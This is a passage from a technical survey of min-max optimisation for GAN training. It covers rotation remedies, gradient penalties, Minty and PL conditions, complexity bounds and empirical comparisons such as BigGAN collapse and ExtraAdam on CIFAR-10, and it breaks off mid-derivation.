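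Problems that are intractable in the worst case can still be manageable in practice. Finding a point close to the global minimum of a nonconvex function is also intractable in general, yet people train large networks successfully by gradient descent. Similarly, in the adversarial training experiments by Mądry and colleagues, gradient ascent from many starting points reached nearly the same loss, although the inner problem is nonconcave. However, gradient descent is at least guaranteed to reach an approximate stationary point in minimisation, and the 2026 proofs show that no efficient algorithm can offer the same guarantee for min-max problems on a box.

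The box is another difference, because GAN weights usually have no fixed limits. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that if f is bounded and x and y are unconstrained, finding an approximate stationary point is easy, because both players can descend f together, as in ordinary minimisation. But y is supposed to maximise f, so the result may be useless as a min-max solution. If f is unbounded, joint descent may not find a stationary point at all. For f = xy, it usually sends x and y to infinity in opposite directions. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) notes that joint descent can easily fail, and cites the difficulty of the general problem as a motivation for seeking stationary points.

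The proofs rule out an efficient method with a guarantee for every smooth function on a box. Researchers who want to guarantee convergence must therefore assume more about f or settle for another kind of solution. They were already studying functions that are nonconvex in x but concave in y before 2020, and the hardness results gave that work a firmer justification. Such structured problems can have precise answers. *Near-Optimal Complexity of Finite-Sum Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) considers an f that is an average over n training examples and strongly concave in y. For a broad class of gradient methods, it determines the number of queries needed up to logarithmic factors. If κ, the ratio of L to the curvature in y, is at most √n, this number grows like n + √n·κ/ε² for a fixed L and starting point, a formula that does not include the number of variables.

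## Algorithms and the assumptions their guarantees need

The hardness proofs rule out an efficient method for all smooth functions, but a method can still be reliable on functions with extra structure. Some researchers changed the updates to fix a failure they had seen in small games. Others looked for conditions on f that guarantee an algorithm will reach a stationary point, though few have checked such conditions on a trained GAN.

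### Remedies for rotation

On f(x, y) = xy, simultaneous gradient descent-ascent (GDA) spirals outwards because each step follows the tangent to a circle. The extragradient method looks ahead before it steps. Write z for the pair (x, y) and v for the game vector field. The method takes a trial step to z′, then returns to z and makes the real step with the gradient from z′:

$$z' = z + h\,v(z), \qquad z_{\text{new}} = z + h\,v(z').$$

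On xy the trial point is (x − hy, y + hx), so the real step leads to ((1 − h²)x − hy, (1 − h²)y + hx). Squaring and adding gives

$$x_{\text{new}}^2 + y_{\text{new}}^2 = (1 - h^2 + h^4)(x^2 + y^2).$$

With h = 0.1, the factor is 0.9901, so each step multiplies the distance to the saddle point by √0.9901 ≈ 0.995. After 100 steps, the distance is about 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times for simultaneous GDA. The distance shrinks for any step size below 1, and it shrinks fastest at about 0.71, where each step reduces it by 13%.

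Extragradient computes two gradients per step. In 1980 Popov reduced this to one by making the trial step with the gradient saved from the previous trial point. This is the optimistic gradient method, which Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues brought to GAN training in 2018. On xy with h = 0.1, after an ordinary first step, it also reaches about 0.61 after 100 steps. *On the One-sided Convergence of Adam-type Algorithms* (Dou and Li, 2021) lists the 2018 result as covering only bilinear games such as xy, with convergence in the limit but no rate.

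Momentum adds a multiple β of the previous step to the current one. A positive β helps in minimisation, where successive steps often point the same way. In a rotating game the previous step follows an older tangent, and a positive β carries the pair further out. Gidel, Hemmat and colleagues therefore proposed a negative β for alternating updates, and proved that the error on bilinear games then falls by a constant factor per step. For small h on xy, each round multiplies the squared distance by roughly

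$$1 + \frac{2\beta h^2}{(1-\beta)^3}.$$

With h = 0.1 and β = −0.5, the distance falls to about 0.86 after 100 rounds. With β = 0, the pair circles forever, and with β = 0.5, it spirals outward.

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger proposed consensus optimisation in 2017. It adds the penalty (γ/2)‖v‖² to both players' losses. For f = xy, ‖v‖² is x² + y², so the penalty pulls both variables towards zero and the eigenvalues become −γ ± i. But ‖v‖ is zero at every stationary point, so the penalty can also pull training towards bad ones. For f = −x²/2 − y²/2, x is at a maximum of its own loss at the origin, and GDA moves away. The penalty subtracts γ from both eigenvalues, 1 and −1, so the origin becomes an attractor when γ is above 1. Extragradient still moves away from the origin here, since it multiplies x by 1 + h + h² at each step. Mescheder and colleagues warn that such spurious attractors can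 be a problem for deep networks, though they are usually harmless in simple examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter independently proposed a narrower penalty that adds only the squared gradient of the discriminator, and only to the generator's loss. To first order, this is the same as unrolling the discriminator by one small step, so this penalty also makes the generator's update partly account for the discriminator's next step.

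Averaging leaves the updates unchanged but returns an average of the points instead of the last one. On xy, the average converges for alternating GDA but not for simultaneous GDA with a fixed step. With h = 0.1 and a start at distance 1, the average of the first 2,000 simultaneous points lies about 105 from the origin. GAN developers usually take a moving average of the generator's weights, which favours recent values. If the two players' parameters circle at one radian per unit of time and the average has a memory of 10 units, the average circles too, at about a tenth of the radius. That may be enough for a good generator even though the training itself still rotates, provided the averaged weights are close enough together for the network to respond almost linearly to changes in them.

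### A faster discriminator

The second kind of failure occurs when the discriminator lags behind the generator. Two-timescale training gives the discriminator the larger step size so it can stay near its best response. Heusel and colleagues claimed in the title of their 2017 paper that GANs trained this way converge to a local Nash equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the discriminator converges to a best response to each fixed generator, that this response varies continuously with the generator's weights, and that the generator converges when the discriminator always plays its best response. Mescheder and colleagues point out that the Dirac-GAN violates the continuity assumption, because its discriminator has no best response unless the generator matches the data exactly.

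Even where the assumptions hold, the limit need not be a Nash equilibrium. On −x² + 5xy − y², training with y updated much faster than x converges to the origin, which is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium. The argument therefore supports convergence to a local minimax point rather than to the local Nash equilibrium claimed in the title.

Fiez and Ratliff proved in 2021 that gradient descent ascent, started close enough, converges quickly to a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if the ratio of ascent to descent step size is large enough (recounted in Ha, 2026, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*). Such an equilibrium is a local minimax point with strict curvature. If f is strongly concave in y, a ratio proportional to κ is enough near such a point. Here κ is the largest rate at which the gradient changes, divided by the curvature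 in y. A ratio that grows more slowly than κ can fail.

### Penalties on the discriminator's slope

In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator still has a nonzero slope w when the generator's point θ reaches the data at 0, and that slope pushes the generator past the data. The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) was one attempted fix. It replaces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between θ and the data, which is log 2 for every nonzero θ and so gives the generator no direction, with the Wasserstein distance |θ|, which decreases as θ approaches 0. To measure this distance, the discriminator maximises −wθ with w limited to [−1, 1].

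If the discriminator always played its best reply, the generator would descend |θ| and reach the data. In practice, the discriminator gets only a fixed number of updates per generator step, so it cannot always keep up with a best reply that jumps between 1 and −1 as θ changes sign. Close to the equilibrium, w is well inside its limits, so the updates are those of plain GDA on −wθ, which is xy with a change of sign. Mescheder and colleagues prove that this training generally does not converge to the equilibrium.

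WGAN-GP, a widely used variant, replaces the hard limit with the penalty (γ/2)(|w| − 1)². This penalty is smallest when the slope w has magnitude 1, but the generator stops moving only when w = 0. Near w = 0, the penalty pushes w away from zero at speed γ. A discriminator update with step size h therefore moves w by about hγ however close the pair is to the equilibrium, so the pair cannot converge to it.

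Both negative results assume a fixed number of updates and a fixed learning rate. Mescheder and colleagues think that keeping the discriminator exactly optimal or using a two-timescale rule might restore convergence. They also acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well in practice and leave open why it does.

A zero-centred penalty, (γ/2)w², pulls the slope towards 0 instead. Write the unpenalised objective as ℓ(wθ) plus a constant. The continuous motion becomes

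$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\ell'(w\theta)\,w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \ell'(w\theta)\,\theta - \gamma w,$$

and the game Jacobian at θ = w = 0 is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\ell'(0) \\ \ell'(0) & -\gamma \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues solve λ² + γλ + ℓ′(0)² = 0, so they are

$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \ell'(0)^2}.$$

Both eigenvalues have negative real parts for every positive γ. For the original GAN loss, ℓ′(0) is −1/2. A weak penalty of γ = 0.1 gives eigenvalues of −0.05 ± 0.50i, so training spirals inward slowly. At γ = 1 both eigenvalues are −0.5 and the rotation is gone. A much stronger penalty slows convergence again. With γ = 10 the eigenvalues are −0.025 and −9.97, because the discriminator is so flat that the generator barely moves.

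For real networks, Mescheder and colleagues penalise the squared gradient of the discriminator's logit with respect to the image, averaged over either the real images (R₁) or the generated ones (R₂). Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem needed curvature in the discriminator's weights, which data on a thin surface may not provide. The penalty adds curvature equal to γ times the average squared rate at which the logit's gradient changes with the weights. This includes gradient components perpendicular to the data surface, which the data do not constrain.

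With this extra curvature, Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous and alternating GDA both converge to an equilibrium if they start close enough to one, with an error that falls by a constant factor per step. The theorem no longer requires nearby generators to cover exactly the same points as the data. It still assumes that some generator reproduces the data perfectly, that the discriminator at equilibrium is zero in a neighbourhood of the data, and that the discriminator can detect any small departure of the generator from the data. A finite network trained on photographs probably violates the first assumption.

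They tested the penalties on four two-dimensional datasets with six network designs, and compared each method at its best settings after 50,000 iterations. R₁ and R₂ came slightly closer to the data distribution than unpenalised training or WGAN-GP. The discriminator trained with the zero-centred penalties was also flat around the data, as the theory predicts.

### The Minty condition

General guarantees need an assumption about f far from the solution as well. The commonest is that a Minty solution exists. This is a point z\* with

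$$\langle v(z),\, z^* - z\rangle \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The inner product is positive when v(z) makes an angle of less than 90° with the direction to z\*. Under this condition, training with infinitesimal steps never increases the distance to z\*, wherever it starts. For xy, the inner product with z\* = (0, 0) is zero everywhere, so the condition just holds, and extragradient adds the missing motion toward z\*. The Dirac-GAN satisfies the condition in the same way, although its objective is nonconvex in θ. *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan, 2020) lists broader families that qualify, including functions that are concave in y and quasiconvex in x (the points where f is below any given level form a convex set). If v also changes at a bounded rate, several methods bring the gradient below ε in about 1/ε²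 steps.

The condition is restrictive because a Minty solution must be a global saddle point, as *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* notes. With y fixed at y\*, the inequality implies that f never decreases as x moves straight away from x\*. Likewise, with x fixed at x\*, f never increases as y moves straight away from y\*. The condition therefore fails for −x² + 5xy − y² and for every GAN that Farnia and Ozdaglar showed to have no Nash equilibrium.

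The Minty condition also rules out a second isolated attractor. If training that starts near another point z′ always converges to z′, then a run that starts slightly closer to z\* than z′ is will end farther from z\* than it began, which the condition forbids. Neural networks usually have duplicate attractors, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. So if a GAN built from neural networks has an isolated stable point whose hidden units differ, the condition cannot hold over its whole weight space.

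The Minty condition can fail even without an adversary. Zhao, Zhu and Zhang (2025) give an example in *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems Solvable via Proximal Gradient* that amounts to minimising −x²/2 on [−1, 1]. The Minty inequality requires z\* to be at least 1 when x = 1 and at most −1 when x = −1, so no z\* satisfies it for every x.

In this example, two points are enough to rule out every candidate. In larger problems, such a refutation may be hard to find. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) shows that an approximate version of deciding whether a Minty solution exists is in coNP, meaning that a "no" answer has evidence a computer can check quickly. It also gives hardness results even for games. A user therefore cannot generally verify the assumption before relying on it.

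*First-order Convergence Theory for Weakly-Convex-Weakly-Concave Min-max Problems* (2018) presents GAN training as an application, and its key assumption is that a Minty solution exists. Dou and Li tested this assumption on GANs trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of small clothing images. They found that it failed, but that their own weaker, one-sided version held.

Dou and Li also found that under Adam, the usual optimiser for GANs, the generator's gradient went to zero while the discriminator's stayed high throughout. The samples were still good after 50,000 iterations. They proved that an extragradient variant of Adam, with a separate schedule for decreasing the learning rates, converges in this one-sided sense. Their measurements cover only two easy datasets, but they suggest that successful training may never reach the kind of point most convergence theorems require,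 where both gradients vanish.

### Weak Minty solutions

Diakonikolas and colleagues relaxed the condition by letting the motion point away from z\* to a limited extent:

$$\langle v(z),\, z^* - z\rangle \ge -\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|v(z)\|^2 \quad \text{for every } z,$$

where z\* is a stationary point and ρ is below 1/(4L), with L the fastest rate at which v changes. Their algorithm, EG+, is extragradient with a trial step longer than the real one. It brings the gradient below ε in about 1/ε² steps, the same order as under the full Minty condition.

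On the function f = −0.05x² + xy + 0.05y², extragradient converges only with the longer look-ahead. Its Jacobian has eigenvalues 0.1 ± i, so even infinitesimal steps spiral outwards. The weak Minty condition holds at the origin with ρ ≈ 0.198, inside the limit of 0.249. Ordinary extragradient with h = 0.1 still spirals outwards, but a trial step of length 1 followed by a real step of 0.5 reduces the distance to the origin by about 18% each iteration.

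But the origin, where the algorithm converges, is the worst nearby point for both players, because the objective has a local maximum in x, the minimizing player's variable, and a local minimum in y, the maximizing player's. Weak Minty solutions need not be saddle points, so they can include bad stationary points as well as good ones.

According to appliedAI, a German AI organisation, the range of ρ for EG+ was also too narrow to cover Hsieh and colleagues' well-known "forsaken" example, in which an unstable cycle surrounds a stable point. CurvatureEG+, a later method by Pethick and colleagues, adapts its step size to the local curvature and does cover this example. This is progress in escaping cycles, but the stationary point the method reaches there is a local minimum in y, so it is another doubtful solution.

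Some simple problems have no weak Minty solution at all. Zhao and colleagues show this for a game equivalent to f = x²y with y ≤ 0, although it has infinitely many stationary points. They instead minimise a gap function, which is zero exactly at the solutions of the stationarity problem and positive elsewhere. Without constraints, this function is a multiple of ‖v‖², the penalty in consensus optimisation, and like that penalty it can lead to a stationary point that is not a minimum. In their example of minimising −x²/2 on [−1, 1], gradient descent on the gap function from any x strictly between −2/3 and 2/3 leads to x = 0, where −x²/2 is largest. They prove fast local convergence under further conditions, including a suitable starting point.

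No one seems to have run a test of the weak Minty condition on a trained GAN comparable to Dou and Li's test of the original condition. Such a test would have to bound ρ over all weights, and measurements along one training run can only disprove such a bound.

### Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz conditions

Another group of guarantees restricts only the maximising player. Let φ(x) be the largest value of f(x, y) over y. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires a constant μ > 0 with

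$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\|^2 \ge \mu\,\big(\varphi(x) - f(x,y)\big) \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

The further f is below its maximum over y, the steeper it must be in y. The function −y² − 3 sin² y satisfies the condition without being concave, because its slope is zero only at its maximum. Under this condition, gradient ascent on y approaches the maximum at a steady rate, and the algorithm can treat the problem as minimising φ.

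The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz (KL) condition allows flatter maxima. Without constraints it requires

$$\|\nabla_y f(x,y)\| \ge c\,\big(\varphi(x) - f(x,y)\big)^{r}$$

for some positive c and r, and r = 1/2 gives the PL condition. The function −y⁴ is too flat near zero for PL but satisfies KL with r = 3/4.

Under either condition, every point where the gradient in y is zero must be a global maximum in y. A discriminator with a single hidden unit violates this. If its logit is b·tanh(a·u), the gradient in a and b is zero at a = b = 0, where the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input. If a better discriminator exists, the left side of the inequality is zero and the right side is positive, so the inequality fails. It also fails for a larger network of this kind when all the weights are zero. The condition could still hold in the region that training visits, but it seems no one has published a check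 of this on a trained GAN.

A local version requires the KL inequality only where y is already nearly optimal. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points* explains that Lu and Wang's 2026 guarantee, which uses this version, requires the algorithm to start from such a y. Finding one means first solving a nonconcave maximisation problem, unless f has other helpful structure.

### Reaching stationary points under a local condition

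In September 2026 Dong, Yao and Zhang, who wrote *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points*, removed the requirement that y's stationary points be maxima. Their method turns the game into the minimisation of one function. For each pair (x, y), let w be the point that maximises f(x, w) − (p/2)‖w − y‖². If p is larger than the fastest rate at which f's gradient changes, this problem is strongly concave and therefore easy. The gain over staying at y is

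$$G(x,y) = f(x,w) - \frac{p}{2}\|w-y\|^2 - f(x,y),$$

which is zero exactly when y's gradient is zero. The algorithm then runs gradient descent in x and y together on f + cG, with a large constant c that forces y towards stationarity. Since this function falls at every step, the algorithm cannot cycle.

To guarantee that the endpoint is stationary for f itself, Dong and colleagues assume that f + cG takes low values only in a bounded region. They also assume that, near points where the gradient in y is zero, moving from y to w changes that gradient at least in proportion to the distance. This holds if f has no direction of zero curvature in y at such points. Under these assumptions, their method reaches a gradient of size ε in about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, which is the usual rate for gradient descent in ordinary nonconvex minimisation.

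The curvature assumption excludes the function xy, which has no curvature in y, and the unpenalised Dirac-GAN at its equilibrium. A zero-centred penalty would supply the missing curvature in the Dirac-GAN. A large discriminator is a harder case, because many changes to its weights have no effect on its output.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on quadratic games with 3 and 30 variables, but not on GANs. It brought the gradients below one millionth after 14,586 and 9,910 gradient evaluations respectively, while joint gradient descent and three versions of GDA diverged. In both games y ends at a saddle of f, from which the maximising player could raise f without limit, so the method met the theorem's guarantee but did not find a min-max solution.

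One of their examples shows the difference in a bounded problem. A regression model chooses x, and an adversary chooses a label between −5 and 5. At the stationary point x = 0 with label 0, the loss is 0, but the worst label would give a loss of 12.5. Although x = 0 is still the best choice, someone who trusted the stationary pair would think the worst-case loss was 0.

### What one-sided problems cost

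If f is nonconvex in x but well behaved in y, researchers can look for more than a stationary pair: an x where φ, the worst-case loss, is nearly flat. Results from September and October 2026 settle much of the question of how many gradient evaluations this takes. The table gives the leading terms without constants and logarithms, followed in brackets by their values for κ = 100 and ε = 0.01. In the PL rows, κ is the gradient's largest rate of change divided by μ.

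| Behaviour in y | Method | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | Best possible | √κ/ε² (10⁵) | κ/ε⁴ (10¹⁰) |
| PL condition | Smoothed alternating GDA | κ/ε² (10⁶) | κ²/ε⁴ (10¹²) |
| PL condition | Two-timescale GDA | κ²/ε² (10⁸) | κ⁴/ε⁴ (10¹⁶) |
| Concave, bounded domain | Best possible | 1/ε³ (10⁶) | 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) |

The first row comes from *Sharp Fresh-Gradient Complexity of Nonconvex–Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proves matching upper and lower bounds for arbitrary randomised algorithms. Colombo, an automated research system at Peking University that runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out nearly all of the research. The full formula for noisy gradients has a further term, κ²/ε², which can dominate when little progress in x is needed. The starting y has only a logarithmic effect on the number of queries, but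 if it can be arbitrarily far from the best reply, no fixed number is enough for problems of every dimension, even with exact gradients.

*Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* (Wu, Gu and Yang, 2026) proved that, for functions that are merely concave in y, the rates of known algorithms are essentially optimal among methods that explore only the coordinates their gradients have revealed. In such problems the best reply can jump as x changes, which puts kinks in φ. The paper therefore uses the slope of a smoothed version of φ, so ε has a slightly different meaning in the last row than in the others.

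The most direct result about GAN-style training is Ha's lower bound for two-timescale GDA under the PL condition. If the ratio of step sizes is fixed and the step sizes never increase, the method cannot beat the rate in the third row. Smoothed alternating GDA, which adds a quadratic pull towards a slowly moving reference point, has a better guarantee. Two-timescale GDA therefore cannot match that guarantee by tuning its two learning rates under these conditions, at least in the worst case.

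Ha also proves that the ratio has to grow like κ². If it grows more slowly, GDA can fail to find a stationary point even with exact gradients, and a ratio larger than necessary slows the generator's progress. For κ = 100, the discriminator's step size has to be on the order of 10,000 times the generator's. In some of Berard and colleagues' MNIST runs, the generator had the larger step size. Training on images may need a much smaller ratio than worst-case functions do, but the guarantee doesn't cover those runs.

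Most of these theorems also need smooth gradients, which networks with ReLU units lack. Earlier work on nonsmooth problems instead assumed weak convexity, meaning that f becomes convex in x after adding a large enough quadratic. Shi and Luo (2026), in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, point out that ReLU networks can violate this assumption too. For example, the function −max(x, 0) has a downward kink that no quadratic can remove. Their algorithms don't need weak convexity and use only values of f, but they still require f to be concave in y. For strongly concave problems, their bound for finding an approximately stationary pair grows with the cube of the number of variables, which is a factor of 10¹⁸ for a network with a million weights.

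## Comparisons of GAN training methods on real images

Most remedies for unstable GAN training came from games with a few parameters or from theorems about behavior near an equilibrium. Only experiments can show whether they help large networks trained on photographs, and the results depend partly on how one scores the images.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Nobody can compute the probability that a GAN assigns to a given image, so researchers compare samples instead. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in their 2017 paper on two-timescale training. To compute it, one passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, and records the activations of one layer. FID treats each set of activations as a normal distribution and measures how far apart the two are:

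$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(S_r + S_g - 2(S_r S_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here m and S are the mean and covariance of the features of the real (r) and generated (g) images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, FID is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 on the real images. A generator that halves the spread (mean 0, standard deviation 1) has an FID of 1, and so does a generator that shifts every sample by 1 (mean 1, standard deviation 2). FID can also be zero when the two distributions differ. For example, a feature that equals −1 or 1 equally often has the same mean and variance as a standard normal distribution.

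Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested FID itself in *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017). FID rose sharply when they removed whole classes from a set of real images, so it detects missing modes. It also ranked models in much the same order when they replaced Inception with another classifier, although both classifiers had been trained on ImageNet. But a program that simply reproduced the training images would get an excellent score. FID is also biased when computed from finite samples, so scores based on different numbers of images are not comparable. Comparing 10,000 real CIFAR-10 training images with the test images gave an average FID of 5.19 rather than zero.

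### Seven losses with the same tuning budget

By 2017 researchers had proposed many GAN losses but had rarely tuned them equally before comparing them. Lucic and colleagues compared seven losses using nearly the same networks and the same budget. For each loss and dataset, they drew 100 random settings of the learning rate, momentum and other hyperparameters, trained a GAN with each, and kept the setting that reached the lowest FID at any point in its run. They then retrained with that setting 50 times from different starting weights. The table gives the mean FID and standard deviation of these reruns, excluding outliers.

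| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original zero-sum | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| Least squares | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| Wasserstein, clipped weights | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
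| DRAGAN (penalty near the data) | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN (autoencoder as discriminator) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

The non-saturating loss beat the original loss on all four datasets. Lucic and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that any loss consistently outperformed the non-saturating one, but their averages look less even than that suggests. The Wasserstein loss with clipped weights had a lower (better) mean FID than the non-saturating loss on every dataset, though the difference on MNIST was tiny. On faces, the version with a gradient penalty averaged 30.0, compared with 55.0 for the non-saturating loss. With 50 reruns, even the three-point gap on CIFAR-10 is too large to come from the starting weights alone. But the reruns do not measure luck in the hyperparameter search, and another 100 random settings might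 have turned up a better configuration for either loss.

The effect of the tuning budget is stronger evidence for the conclusion. A generally worse loss could beat a better one if it was given more trials, and with few trials the differences between losses were not statistically significant. Hyperparameter ranges chosen on Fashion-MNIST carried over to other datasets for the non-saturating loss but less reliably for the Wasserstein loss, which matters to anyone who cannot do 100 runs.

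The study used one modest network design, and according to the paper, larger networks and harder images might widen the gaps. It also used the same learning rate for both players, so it provides little evidence about two-timescale training.

### BigGAN and late collapse

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, greatly enlarged an existing GAN for ImageNet photographs. Their BigGAN models lowered the best FID at 128 × 128 pixels from 18.65 to 7.4. But the large runs eventually broke down, with image quality falling from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations. Brock and colleagues therefore saved the networks at intervals and reported scores from just before the breakdown. This breakdown differs from mode collapse, in which the generated images lose variety.

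| Images per batch | Relative width | Other BigGAN changes | Iteration of collapse | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | no | none by 1,000,000 | 18.65 |
| 1,024 | 1 | no | none by 1,000,000 | 14.88 |
| 2,048 | 1 | no | 732,000 | 12.39 |
| 2,048 | 1.5 | no | 295,000 | 9.54 |
| 2,048 | 1 | yes | 371,000 | 10.48 |
| 2,048 | 1.5 | yes | 165,000 | 8.51 |

Wider networks produced better images but collapsed sooner. The effect of batch size on collapse is less clear from the table. The run with 2,048 images per batch collapsed after processing about 1.5 billion images, while the run with 1,024 ended after about one billion and might have collapsed too if it had continued.

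The most visible warning sign was in the generator, where the largest singular value of the weight matrix in a few layers grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. This value measures how much a layer can stretch its input. When Brock and colleagues capped these values directly, the explosion stopped but training still collapsed, so the explosion was a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause.

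Next they tried R₁, the gradient penalty on real images from Mescheder and colleagues' convergence theorem. At the recommended strength of 10, it prevented the collapse but cut the Inception Score by 45%. At a strength of 1, the weakest that prevented sudden collapse, the score fell by 20%. Dropout and other ways of restraining the discriminator had similar drawbacks. The theorem is about whether training converges, and a stable run can still produce worse images than an unstable one stopped before it collapses.

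In another set of experiments, they went back 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse, changed one setting and resumed training. Doubling the learning rates caused an immediate collapse, even though the doubled rates were normally safe at the start of a run. Lowering only the discriminator's rate had the same effect. Lowering only the generator's rate could delay the collapse by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving. The discriminator remained stable when they froze the generator, but when they froze the discriminator, the generator collapsed at once and drove the discriminator's loss, normally between 0 and 3, above 300.

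These results fit the idea that the discriminator has to keep up with the generator. They also show that giving it an advantage is not enough to prevent collapse, since BigGAN's discriminator already had two updates per generator update and, in most models, four times the generator's learning rate. Increasing the number of discriminator updates further either made no difference or delayed the collapse but worsened image quality.

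The finite dataset may be part of the explanation. The discriminator classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real but only 50–55% of held-out ones, so it had largely memorised the training set. On a collection of 292 million photographs, over a hundred times larger than ImageNet, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations. This suggests that dataset size matters, but the two collections also differ in other ways, and giving the discriminator less capacity to memorise ImageNet made the results worse. The standard convergence theorems concern objectives averaged over the whole data distribution, so they don't account for memorisation.

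The ranking of losses on smaller networks did not carry over to BigGAN. The Wasserstein loss had done well in the comparison by Lucic and colleagues, but BigGAN could not train stably with it for more than a few thousand iterations, even with gradient penalties and some retuning. Brock and colleagues instead used a hinge loss, which ignores examples that the discriminator already classifies with enough confidence.

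BigGAN's results also show how much scores depend on sampling. Redrawing any noise value above a threshold makes the images more typical and less varied. At its best setting, this "truncation trick" improved FID at 128 × 128 pixels from 8.7 to 7.7 without retraining. A lower threshold raised the Inception Score to 206, above the 166 of real validation photographs, but worsened FID to 25. A one-point FID difference between two papers can therefore come from how they draw samples.

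### Extragradient and optimistic methods on images

Extragradient and optimistic steps correct the rotation on f(x, y) = xy. For images, researchers usually combine them with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *ExtraAdam*, for instance, uses Adam for both the trial step and the real step of extragradient. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* compared such methods on CIFAR-10, with an extensive hyperparameter search for each and five runs of 500,000 generator updates. The best FIDs with a residual network and the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty were as follows.

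| Optimiser | Latest weights | Moving average of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous | 23.74 | 21.89 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps per generator step | 21.65 | 20.69 |
| ExtraAdam | 19.42 | 16.78 |
| Optimistic Adam | 18.88 | 16.91 |

When both used averaging, ExtraAdam improved on alternating Adam by about four points without needing more computation. ExtraAdam computes four gradients per generator update, two for each player, while alternating Adam with five discriminator steps computes six. ExtraAdam also tolerated a wider range of learning rates.

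The advantage depended on the network and loss. With a plain convolutional network and clipped weights, ExtraAdam still had the best Inception Score, 6.38 against 6.05 for simultaneous Adam, but Optimistic Adam scored only 5.74. With the same network and a gradient penalty, ExtraAdam and alternating Adam scored almost the same, 6.22 and 6.25. Berard and colleagues likewise found ExtraAdam only slightly better than Adam on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

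Mishchenko, Kovalev and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient*, got a less favourable result for ExtraAdam on Fashion-MNIST. Plain Adam was faster when they counted each ExtraAdam iteration as two, since it needs twice as many gradients. The comparison used simple networks and three runs. Extragradient without Adam's step sizes did not do very well on the larger datasets. They also saw no significant effect of negative momentum on speed or stability, and in a test on four Gaussian clusters positive momentum sometimes helped, contrary to what one would expect from the game xy. They called the message from their GAN experiments "very vague".

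Their theoretical contribution concerns the noise from small batches. Suppose each batch gives the game bxy, where b is 3 or −1 with equal probability, so that the average game is xy. If b₁ is the value in the trial step and b₂ the value in the real step, one step of extragradient multiplies the squared distance to the solution by

$$(1 - h^2 b_1 b_2)^2 + h^2 b_2^2.$$

For h = 0.1, the average of this factor is 1.0325 if the two steps use independent batches, so the distance tends to grow. If both steps use the same batch, the average is 0.9541 and the distance shrinks, so Mishchenko and colleagues recommend reusing the batch. Yet the version of ExtraAdam that did well on CIFAR-10 drew a new batch for the update step. Either the noise there was mild, or Adam and the rest of the set-up compensated for it. A method's behaviour on noisy bilinear games did not predict its results on images very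 well.

### R3GAN on stacked digits

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced R3GAN, which combines the relativistic pairing loss with gradient penalties. The loss removes the bad basins behind some mode collapse, and the penalties damp rotation.

The pairing loss alone does nothing about rotation. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator gives the real point a score of 0 and the generated point a score of wθ, so the pairing objective is

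$$\log \sigma(0 - w\theta) = -\log\big(1 + e^{w\theta}\big).$$

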